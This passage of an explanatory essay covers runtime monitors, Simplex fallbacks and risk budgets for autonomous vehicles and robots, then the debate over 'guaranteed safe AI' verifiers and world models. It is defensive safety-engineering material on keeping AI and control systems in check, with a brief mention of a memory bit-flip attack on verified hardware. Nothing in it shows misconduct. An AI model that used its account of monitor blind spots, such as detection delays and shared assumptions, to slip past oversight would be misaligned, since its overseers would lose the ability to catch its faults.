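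*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on safety rules for self-driving cars, explains how monitoring completes the proof during operation. The theorem covers every state the model can reach from a safe start. When the monitor confirms that the model allows the change from the previous state to the present one, the theorem also covers the present state. ModelPlex resembles an older design called Simplex, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one. According to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs because its checks come with a proof and cover the physical behaviour as well as the control decisions.

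The checks have three main limits:

- The monitor can reject a bad command before it takes effect, but it detects a physical deviation only after it has happened. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that the monitor then detects it at the earliest possible point. But Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback is safe only if there is a known limit on how far reality deviates from the model.
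- The monitor checks only the moments at which the sensors take readings. Without that same limit, it can't rule out a deviation between them.
- A real sensor would almost never show exactly 9.7 litres. Engineers therefore have to include measurement error and disturbances in the model and prove safety again with these included. If they allow for more error, the monitor raises fewer false alarms, but the proof becomes harder.

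A constant sensor bias that is present from the start also passes the checks, because the measured distance to an obstacle still falls by speed times time, as the model predicts.

### Estimating the risk of a violation

A monitor can also use a model to estimate how likely an accident is. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway while vehicles cross it. The aircraft's cameras give only uncertain positions for the vehicles, and the monitor estimates the probability that one will come too close within a given number of steps.

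The method uses a *hidden Markov model*, in which the system moves at random between states that the monitor can't observe directly, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The method estimates these probabilities from simulated runs, so it stores a range for each one instead of a single value. The monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the ranges. If the true model is among them, the reported risk is never lower than the risk calculated from the true model.

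The ranges start almost as wide as possible and narrow as data arrive. Suppose one range starts at 0.01 to 0.99, with a weight equal to 10 observations. If 30 of 100 visits to a state lead to a particular next state, the updated range is about 0.27 to 0.36. After 10,000 visits in one batch with the same proportion, the range is only 0.001 wide. But the observed proportion still has a sampling error of about 0.005, so the true probability usually lies outside the range. The method gives an old range less weight when new data contradict it. Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true values with unlimited data, but with limited data the condition for never underestimating the risk may not hold.

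In most of the experiments, the ranges still made the monitor more cautious. In a simulation of two robots, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, while the version with ranges almost always overestimated it. The results were worse when the researchers withheld some of the state variables. In a simplified game of snakes and ladders, the version with ranges then underestimated the risk in many runs. The convergence proof doesn't apply there, because it assumes that the model has the right states. In a larger version of the runway problem, all the learned monitors were far from the ideal one.

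### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a limit on an error without a model of how the error arises. Suppose engineers measure the error of the distance estimate once in each of 99 test drives and use the 95th smallest error as the limit. If these drives and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, the error measured in the next drive is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore stays within the limit with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution of the errors.

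Setting a limit that errors exceed at most once in 1,000 drives requires at least 999 test drives. This probability is an average over all conditions, so errors may exceed the limit much more often at night or in dangerous states, as they did with the Kalman filter's 95% interval. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point to recent conformal limits that vary with the state. Engineers could use these to specify, for example, a larger permitted error at 80 metres than at 20.

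Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a moving vehicle, since shuffling successive readings of a braking car would produce a very different sequence. Kurečka and colleagues consider the assumption generally unsuitable for such data. Even if engineers compare whole drives instead of single readings, new traffic or a new sensor can break the assumption. Li and colleagues give the example in their survey of operating data that follow a different distribution from the calibration data, in which case the conformal guarantee no longer applies.

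Researchers have extended the method in several ways to deal with this problem, such as by weighting the calibration data. If 10% of the test drives were in rain but 40% of real drives are, engineers can give each rainy test drive a weight of 4 and each dry one a weight of two thirds. This works only if they know the new share of rainy drives and if the errors in each kind of weather stay the same.

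Another extension, adaptive conformal prediction, widens the limit after each error that exceeds it and tightens it slightly after each one that doesn't. With suitable step sizes, errors exceed the limit 5% of the time in the long run, even if the data change arbitrarily. But the method needs the true distance after each estimate, which is seldom available on the road. The large errors can also cluster, so every error during a snowstorm could exceed the limit even if only 5% do over the year.

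Engineers can also monitor exchangeability by betting that the ranks of new errors are not evenly spread. An alarm would mean that the old limit may no longer be valid, but it wouldn't provide a new one.

### Combining several assumption monitors

A safety proof usually depends on several assumptions, each of which may need its own monitor. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine the monitors' outputs in three steps:

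1. Prove that the system is safe if a logical combination of assumptions holds, such as "the starting position is in this region and the sensor noise is below this limit".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that reports a probability that it holds, and *calibrate* it on recorded data. In a calibrated monitor, the assumption really holds in 90% of the cases where the monitor reports 0.9.
3. Combine the probabilities according to the logical formula. If both of two assumptions must hold and they are independent, the combined probability is the product.

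If the proof is correct, the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that the assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues use this to show that if the combined monitor overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most some amount, it overstates the probability of safety by no more than that amount.

If redundant sensors can fail together, as the radar and laser sensor may in fog, assuming independence makes the combined monitor overstate safety. But when two assumptions must both hold and can fail from a shared cause, treating them as independent makes the monitor too cautious. For example, if each holds with probability 0.9, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81, but the true probability that both hold may be as high as 0.9.

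The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, each with two assumption monitors. For the car, the product of the monitors' outputs differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.29 and 0.24 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the product's average error was 0.107, only slightly lower than the better monitor's 0.111. When the researchers grouped the product's values into ten ranges of confidence, it overstated safety by about 0.18 in the worst range in both studies, so a reported 90% chance of safety could have been closer to 70%.

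Calibration also needs recorded cases in which engineers know whether each assumption was true. If operating conditions differ from those in the recorded cases, the reported probabilities may be wrong. Conformal prediction has the same limitation.

### What a run without an alarm shows

These methods check different things, so a run without an alarm means something different for each:

| Method | What it checks | What it relies on | What follows without an alarm |
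|---|---|---|---|
| Betting monitor | Whether outcomes fit the predicted probabilities | A stated set of distributions for each observation | No general conclusion about the model |
| ModelPlex | Whether each observed step is possible in the proved model | Readings within the errors that the model allows | The present state is safe, but the next may not be |
| Learned Markov monitor | The risk of a violation in the next steps | The right states, and ranges that contain the true probabilities | The risk is below the alarm threshold |
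| Conformal prediction | Whether an error or score exceeds a calibrated limit | Exchangeable data, or a known or observable change | No guarantee for the particular case |
| Confidence composition | How probable it is that a proof's assumptions hold | Calibrated monitors and known dependence between assumptions | Safety is probable, to within the calibration error |

The guarantee for betting monitors limits false alarms but not missed detections. Engineers can calculate the chance of a false alarm because a true model specifies the probability of every observation. But a model can be wrong in countless ways, and the chance of detection is different for each.

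In the wind example, the best fixed bet needs about 59 moves to reject the model if the true success probability is 0.95. If the true probability is 0.86, just above the permitted maximum of 0.85, the best bet needs about 7,500 moves. The test also can't detect a fault that occurs only in snow while the system is driving on a dry road.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is false on a given trip, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of trips when the model is true. If the monitor detects 95% of faults, the chance that the model is false after a trip without an alarm is about 0.05%. If the monitor can't distinguish the fault from normal operation, that chance is still 1%, even though the false-alarm rate is the same. Engineers can estimate the detection rate by introducing faults in tests, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of faults they introduce.

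## What the system does when an assumption fails

A monitor that detects a false assumption makes the vehicle safer only if the vehicle has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. Engineers have to settle both before the vehicle drives, because at 15 m/s it travels 15 metres for every second it spends choosing a response.

### What to write down for each assumption

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that use learned models to act physically, lists what engineers should specify for each monitored condition. For a vehicle that compares two range sensors, an entry might look like this:

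| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The biases of the two range sensors differ by at most 1.1 metres |
| Signal and update rate | The difference between their readings, ten times a second, averaged over the last 100 |
| Threshold | An average difference of 0.63 metres in either direction |
| Response and deadline | Slow to 5 m/s within 2 seconds of the alarm |
| Authority | The braking controller acts on its own; a technician approves the return to normal speed |

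The deadline in this entry is incomplete because it starts at the alarm, and the average may take several seconds to cross the threshold after a bias appears. The framework requires detection and response together to take less time than the hazard takes to become unrecoverable. According to the framework, monitors can also fail, so the entry should state what the vehicle does when the monitor stops reporting or its data are out of date.

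### How much time the monitor has

Suppose a betting monitor needs 59 readings to raise an alarm, as in the earlier wind example. At ten readings a second this takes 5.9 seconds, and a vehicle at 15 m/s travels about 89 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 19 more metres to stop (15² / (2 × 6)).

On an empty road, the 89 metres do no harm. In the worst case, the fault begins just as an obstacle comes within range, and the vehicle doesn't brake for it until the alarm. Let D be the distance to the obstacle at that moment, v the speed, a the deceleration, and t the time from the start of the fault until the brakes act. The vehicle stops in time if

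v t + v² / (2a) ≤ D

If D is 40 metres, a vehicle at 15 m/s has 1.4 seconds for t, or 14 readings. The monitor can't meet this limit, since it needs 27 readings even in its luckiest run. The engineers have four options:

- Drive more slowly. With t at 5.9 seconds, the speed limit is 6.2 m/s.
- Use sensors that see further. At 15 m/s, the vehicle would have to detect the obstacle 107 metres ahead.
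- Take about 42 readings a second. This works only if each reading still provides as much new evidence as before.
- Accept that the monitor will catch only larger faults in time. To raise an alarm in 14 readings, it needs about four times as much evidence per reading as in the wind example. If the monitor compares two range sensors with 1 metre of noise each, a bias of roughly 0.9 metres in one of them provides that much.

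These figures use the average detection time, but about 40% of runs in the wind example take longer than 59 readings, so a deadline has to allow for slower runs. With a stricter false-alarm limit of one in a million, the monitor needs about 272 readings, and the vehicle travels 408 metres before the alarm. A one-second pause between the alarm and braking, like the one in Uber's software, would leave only 0.4 of the 1.4 seconds for detection.

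### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* builds a similar calculation into the control software. A decision module switches between a high-performance controller, which may be an unverifiable neural network, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all safety constraints, and *recoverable* if the verified controller can keep the system safe from there on. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 10 metres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

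For a vehicle at 15 m/s that makes ten control decisions a second, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command, such as accelerating at 2 m/s².
2. The decision module calculates the worst state that could result before its next decision. The vehicle would travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.2 m/s, from which it needs 19.3 metres to stop.
3. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. This requires the obstacle to be at least 20.8 metres away now.
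4. If not, the verified controller takes over and brakes.
5. The decision module can return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

The verified controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify this controller in advance and instead checks its commands during operation.

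For most machines, engineers can only approximate the set of recoverable states. If the approximation is too large, the system may switch too late, and if it is too small, the system switches too often and loses performance. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by using several verified controllers. They calculate recoverable regions for each controller at design time, and the decision module combines the ones that fit the current situation. On a path-following robot, the decision module took 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

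Jäger and colleagues compare Simplex with two alternatives. A *safety filter* changes each unsafe command as little as possible, but it may have to solve an optimisation problem in every control period and may not finish in time. Near the edge of the safe region, it can also switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. *Blending* gives the verified controller more influence as danger approaches. This is smoother but harder to prove safe, because the two commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands can steer the system straight into it.

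### Failures that defeat both controllers

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the high-performance controller. The system is safe only if the decision module and the verified controller work correctly, which requires their assumptions about the environment to be true.

Suppose the engineers add 2 metres to the switching distance of 20.8 metres to allow for errors in the distance estimate. The decision module then switches at an estimated 22.8 metres, but if the range sensor reads 5 metres too long, the obstacle is really 17.8 metres away. The verified controller brakes as designed, but the vehicle needs 18.75 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 3.4 m/s. The high-performance controller's only error was relying on the same estimate.

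A wet road can have the same effect even if the distance is correct. If the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 22.8 metres, it hits the obstacle at 6.5 m/s.

Engineers can look for such shared assumptions by listing the assumptions of each controller and of the decision module separately. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from a contract that states what the component assumes about its environment. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report "unknown" or "degraded" when such an assumption fails, instead of passing on an estimate that looks normal. The decision module could then use that report to decide when to switch controllers. But a component can report only the failures it detects, so a separate sensor for the fallback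 is still valuable.

### A risk budget

Even a well-designed fallback can do harm if the vehicle uses it unnecessarily. A vehicle that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. For a single assumption, engineers can estimate the rate of harm as:

(rate of violations) × (chance of a missed or late alarm) × (chance of harm in that case) + (rate of false alarms) × (chance of harm from each)

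Suppose an assumption fails once in 10,000 hours, a missed or late alarm leads to a crash 2% of the time, and one unnecessary emergency stop in 100,000 causes a crash. All these numbers are illustrative. The engineers can then compare different thresholds, where a less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more violations:

| False alarms | Missed or late alarms | Crashes per million hours from missed or late alarms | Crashes per million hours from false alarms | Total |
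|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no monitor) | 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| One a day | 10% | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| One in 10 days | 20% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One in 100 days | 40% | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.80 |

The monitor with one false alarm in ten days is the best of these, although it misses twice as many violations as the most sensitive one. If the vehicle slowed down gently after an alarm, and this protected it just as well but caused a tenth as many crashes per false alarm, the most sensitive monitor would be best, with a total of 0.24.

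The formula leaves out cases where the alarm is timely but the response fails. If the response fails 5% of the time and the chance of a crash is then also 2%, these cases add 0.08 crashes per million hours to the third row.

The false-alarm rate is the easiest factor to measure, because engineers can count alarms during ordinary driving and check whether the assumption was true each time. They can use tests with introduced faults to estimate how often alarms are missed or late, within the limits described earlier. They can also measure how often a known assumption is violated if they can reliably recognise violations. By the 3/n rule, showing that violations occur less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a violation. Engineers have to rely on judgement to estimate the rate of violations nobody has thought of.

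Estimating the chance of harm takes both measurement and judgment. Simulations and accident records can show how often a sudden stop causes a collision, but that rate depends on who is on the road and how they react.

These judgements can change the design. If violations are ten times more frequent than the engineers assumed, the most sensitive monitor becomes the best. It results in 2.4 crashes per million hours, compared with 4.0 for the monitor they would have chosen.

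### Choosing a response

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that no response is safe in every situation. The common ones compare as follows:

| Response | When it helps | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The vehicle needs more time or a shorter stopping distance | Fast traffic is close behind, or the machine is an aircraft that needs speed to stay in the air |
| Widen the uncertainty | The estimate has become less precise, and the planner keeps a larger distance in response | The sensor is biased, and a larger predicted variance makes the filter rely on it more |
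| Switch sensors | The software knows which sensor has failed | It excludes the healthy sensor, or the replacement has the same fault |
| Stop | The machine is stable at rest and in a safe place | A robot is balancing or carrying a person, or a vehicle is in a fast lane |
| Hand over to a person | The situation is ambiguous and there is time to think | The hazard develops within seconds, or the person doesn't know what has failed |

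Slowing down is often a good first response because it is easy to reverse and the stopping distance falls with the square of the speed. Slowing from 15 m/s to 7.5 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 19 metres to less than 5. But slowing down doesn't correct a biased distance estimate, so the vehicle must also keep a larger gap or use another sensor.

If a person needs five seconds to take over, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 75 metres in that time. The framework therefore uses automatic protection for fast physical hazards and gives people the decisions that allow more time. At a handover, the system should tell the person the current state, the hazard, the available actions and the time remaining. It should also record who is in control, because otherwise the person and the system may each wait for the other to act.

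Engineers can also combine responses, for example by having a betting monitor slow the vehicle when its wealth reaches 20 and stop it at a million. By Ville's inequality, if the model is true, the vehicle has at most a 5% chance of ever slowing unnecessarily and at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever stopping unnecessarily. In the wind example, the second alarm comes about 213 readings after the first. In that time, a vehicle that has slowed to 5 m/s travels about 107 metres, compared with 320 metres at 15 m/s.

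After the system responds to a failed assumption, the vehicle may be able to continue with reduced capabilities. The framework recommends explicitly defining the limits of this reduced mode and returning to normal operation only once the cause is resolved. It also recommends limiting automatic retries, since each one can add wear, delay or further contact with the surroundings.

### Testing detection and response together

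A detector's accuracy alone doesn't show whether its alarms prevent harm. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, tested a complete system called AESOP, mainly on a delivery drone. It works in three stages:

1. A fast detector uses a language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers, and compares this list with those from earlier safe operation. If nothing similar is on record, it raises an alarm.
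2. A larger, slower language model judges whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, chooses a fallback, such as landing in a field.
3. While the drone waits for the answer, its planner keeps every fallback on offer within reach. This usually makes the drone slow down.

In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a recovery path only after a danger was detected succeeded in 15%. Sinha and colleagues also prove that the drone will reach the chosen fallback if it moves as modelled, the language model answers within a known time, and a feasible plan exists at the start.

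The 100% result measures whether the drone reached the fallback, not whether the language model chose the right one. In a separate test with written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. In the timing tests, it took 19 seconds on average to answer, but the simulation allowed 1.5 seconds. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but engineers would still have to measure the speed and accuracy of the model they use.

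AESOP can only choose from fallbacks defined in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025) removes this limit with a system called FORTRESS. During normal operation, large models identify possible landing places and list ways things could go wrong, such as flying near people. After an alarm, a fast planner uses this information to find a safe path. With the best of three language models for the task, FORTRESS recognised 82% of dangerous scene descriptions from a walking robot and 98% of safe ones. It still needs a separate monitor to raise the alarm and a model of how the robot moves.

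Language models may also be poor at detecting purely physical faults. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) tested AESOP's detector on data from a robotic crane. The detector struggled with raw joint measurements, so the speeds first had to be translated into words such as "slow" and "very fast".

In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a real robot packing reels detected 15 of 18 failures and recovered from 13 of those 15. The robot started no unnecessary recoveries in 40 trials, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the rate is below about 7.5% per trial.

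Even when detection works, there may be very little time to respond. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that predicted every fall of a walking robot in simulation. Under the strongest pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction. That may be enough time to soften the fall, but not for a person to intervene.

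Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, show that a monitor can detect a fault too late to save the mission. They gave simulated vehicles faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A monitor that checked only the present state detected a fault in 41% of runs, but the vehicles still completed only 44% of their missions, the same as without a monitor. With a monitor that predicted the consequences of each command, detection rose to 59% of runs and the vehicles completed 73% of their missions. A Simplex system that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, because a vehicle can enter a restricted area without coming close to a collision.

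*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compared responses by saving the state of simulated robot arms at regular intervals, then returning to these states and trying different responses, 128,340 times in all. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had a saved state from which simply continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. With a scripted recovery movement, the number rose to 33. In other test conditions, the same movement made recovery less likely.

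They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if the robot responds to each alarm by starting the task again. For one monitor, the calculation goes as follows, with the cost of a restart as the unit:

1. Without a monitor, 13.7% of attempts fail, or about 0.16 failures for every success.
2. The monitor detects 88% of failures, on average 87 steps before the attempt would time out. This saves about 0.08 units per failure.
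3. A false alarm costs about 1.24 units, because the robot has to start again on a task it would have completed.
4. The monitor breaks even if it raises a false alarm in 0.16 × 0.08 / 1.24, or about 1%, of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

The actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without the monitor. Even with perfect detection, the monitor would have helped only if the rate had been about 3% or lower. None of the monitors demonstrably reduced costs in the two main test conditions, although most did well on the usual measures of detection. One reduced costs in some tests with a weaker robot controller that failed more often.

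All the failures in this study were timeouts, so an alarm could save only time. An alarm in a vehicle may prevent a crash, which is worth many more false alarms, but crashes are also much rarer than failed attempts by a robot arm. If one trip in a million would end in a crash, and a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even a monitor that prevents every crash is worth using only if it raises false alarms on fewer than about one trip in 100.

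## Whether a model of the open world can be verified

A risk budget covers only the assumptions that engineers have listed. Since the 1980s, philosophers and scientists have argued about whether engineers can ever list enough of them to prove what a machine will do in the open world, where people, weather and other machines affect it in ways its designers don't control. The argument revived in 2023, when AI researchers began proposing such proofs for systems far more capable than a braking controller.

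### Early arguments about proof and the world

On 5 October 1960, a US early-warning radar in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon, which its designers had not anticipated. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to explain what a proof of correctness leaves out.

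Smith distinguishes a program's relation to a model, which mathematics can describe exactly, from the model's relation to the world, which no comparable theory covers. A proof shows that the program agrees with its specification, but if both rest on a model that omits the moon, the proof won't reveal the omission. Smith therefore finds the word "correct" misleading, because the proof shows only that two descriptions are consistent.

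An engineer could easily add the moon to the model, but that would fix only one omission, after it had already caused a false alarm. It would give no reason to think the model has no other omissions.

The philosopher James Fetzer found the same gap inside the computer. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that a proof can establish what an algorithm does on an abstract machine, because the axioms define how that machine behaves. For a real chip, the axioms are claims about circuits, which only observation can support.

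Ten computer scientists replied in a joint letter to the journal that the article was ill-informed and dangerous and distorted the aims of their field. Others replied more calmly that specialists already knew that a proof about a program doesn't cover the hardware. John Dobson and Brian Randell agreed that specialists knew this, but thought the public image of verification suggested otherwise. So the disagreement was more about what outsiders had been led to expect from a proof than about what a proof covers.

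Fetzer's distinction has practical consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In one such attack, a program reads a row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A model that treats memory as a table of stored values doesn't include this effect.

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, using "verify" in its everyday sense of showing that something is true. One use of such models is to predict whether groundwater could carry radioactive waste out of a repository. Natural systems are open, so a model needs inputs that nobody can measure completely, such as the permeability of the rock between boreholes.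 Different models can also fit the same observations, for instance when two errors cancel. Likewise, the biased range sensor's readings fit many combinations of distance and bias equally well.

On this view, a successful prediction only partly confirms a model. Engineers have two replies. First, they can close off part of an otherwise open system, for example by fencing a railway line. Second, a safety proof often needs only a limit. The repository's designers don't have to know the exact permeability of the rock if they can show that it is low enough everywhere. But that limit also covers rock that nobody has measured, and an undiscovered crack between two boreholes would make the permeability there exceed it.

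### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proof covers only a model, and ask how good the model can become. Their proposal has three components. A *world model* (their term for an environment model) describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier could check only the AI system's outputs, not their effects.

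The world model need not describe everything. It has to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and where feasible it should *over-approximate* them, which means allowing more behaviour than reality can produce. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to make such a model trustworthy:

- Use many models instead of one. The verifier can check the system against a whole set of models, or weight each by its probability given the data. This guards against a single learned model that is confidently wrong in a new situation.
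- Describe what people could do instead of predicting what they will do. The model lists possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to check every one.
- Mark the limits of each part of the model, and represent uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability separately from ordinary chance.
- Let human experts audit the model. AI systems could write it as a readable program, so that experts can inspect its assumptions.
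- Check the model against observations during operation, and switch to a trustworthy backup system if they disagree.

The researchers also rank approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the software |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which engineers can test against models from the scientific literature |
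| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A *sound abstraction* describes the world in coarser terms but never rules out anything that the underlying laws allow. One system can combine models at different levels, such as a stronger model for its own sensors than for the people around it.

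Uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. Suppose engineers have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far. If a system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, it will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps a second and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is 96.5% for an hour and 99.94% for a minute. Guarantees over shorter periods are therefore easier to support, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must be verified again or move to a safe state.

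The formula takes ε as an input. Evidence for the value of ε has to come from measurements and expert judgement, and is subject to all the limits on testing described earlier.

Some critics object that no proof can reduce the failure rate of an AI system in the physical world to zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't require a zero failure rate, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they write that provably safe systems could counteract each of the catastrophic AI risks on a list that includes bioterrorism and automated warfare. Martinez Suñe's more modest claim could be true even if this one is false.

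Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. One answer is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. Another answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true and a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are accurate enough.

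### Missing laws and missing data

Nora Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the two most substantive critiques she knows are an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson argues that any proof will apply only to a severely simplified version of the world. He points to NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified the design of its landing computer, but this did not guarantee that the landing would succeed. He adds that even a model with the right laws needs detailed data about the starting state, and we cannot get such data for living things.

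Current biology supports his doubts about exact simulation. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell with a minimal genome, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, about a millionth of the whole brain, takes up 1.4 petabytes of data.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time listing the possible threats and asking directly why each would or wouldn't cause harm. Reality is also partly unknown, not just complicated. Proving that a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", he says.

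He also thinks even small language models have far too many internal parameters for formal tools to handle. But Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a proof about the parameters, because a verifier can check a proposed plan or program without knowing how the AI system produced it.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that the fundamental laws of physics are already known for everyday conditions, and that a proof about a system doesn't require simulating it. His example is a weight on a spring. Its kinetic and stored energy add up to a constant, so anyone who knows the total can calculate a limit on how far the weight will ever move. With a spring stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a total energy of 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting position, whatever its starting point.

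The example shows that a proof can avoid both long simulations and detailed starting data. But the limit holds only if nothing outside the system adds energy, and Oreskes and colleagues said that natural systems violate this kind of assumption. Nobody knows of a similarly simple quantity that limits what a new virus can do to a human body. Even where the underlying laws are known, engineers usually base their models of friction, turbulence or material strength on measurements rather than deriving them from particle physics.

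Ammann answers that a safety model has to be accurate but not exact. A model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, and that limit can hold even if nobody knows the full starting state. She adds that a simplified model can be good enough for its purpose. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. In matches against people, the robot beat all the beginners and about half of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the simplified bat's error. A robot that loses a rally because of that error can play the next one, so its success is weak evidence that a simplified model can support a safety guarantee.

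Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of Dickson's point about data. They write that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. They propose inferring these facts from observations and being cautious about the remaining uncertainty. How much caution is needed, and whether anything useful would still pass the verifier, depends on what the guarantee is supposed to rule out.

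### What a useful guarantee has to model

Much of the dispute about DNA comes from the fact that "a provably safe DNA synthesiser" can mean very different things. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine machines that refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Elsewhere in the same paper, they give the much easier example of a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The possible guarantees need very different models:

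| Guarantee | What the model must describe | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list | The machine, its software and the list | Whether unlisted sequences are harmful, and whether someone could assemble a listed one from harmless fragments |
| The machine makes only sequences with a valid digital signature | The machine and the signature system | Whether the people who signed were right |
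| No sequence gives a virus a way into human cells | How viral proteins interact with the surface of every type of human cell | Harm by other routes, such as toxins |
| No sequence is harmful to people | Human biology and the ways people might use the product | What counts as harm |

Hatfield-Dodds's estimate of a thousand years applies to the last row. Engineers could attempt the first two rows with existing methods, because they can design the machine to make a proof about it feasible. This is Omohundro's general strategy. He wants to design new systems for verification rather than verify arbitrary ones, so that an attacker of a specified kind provably can't, for example, extract a secret key.

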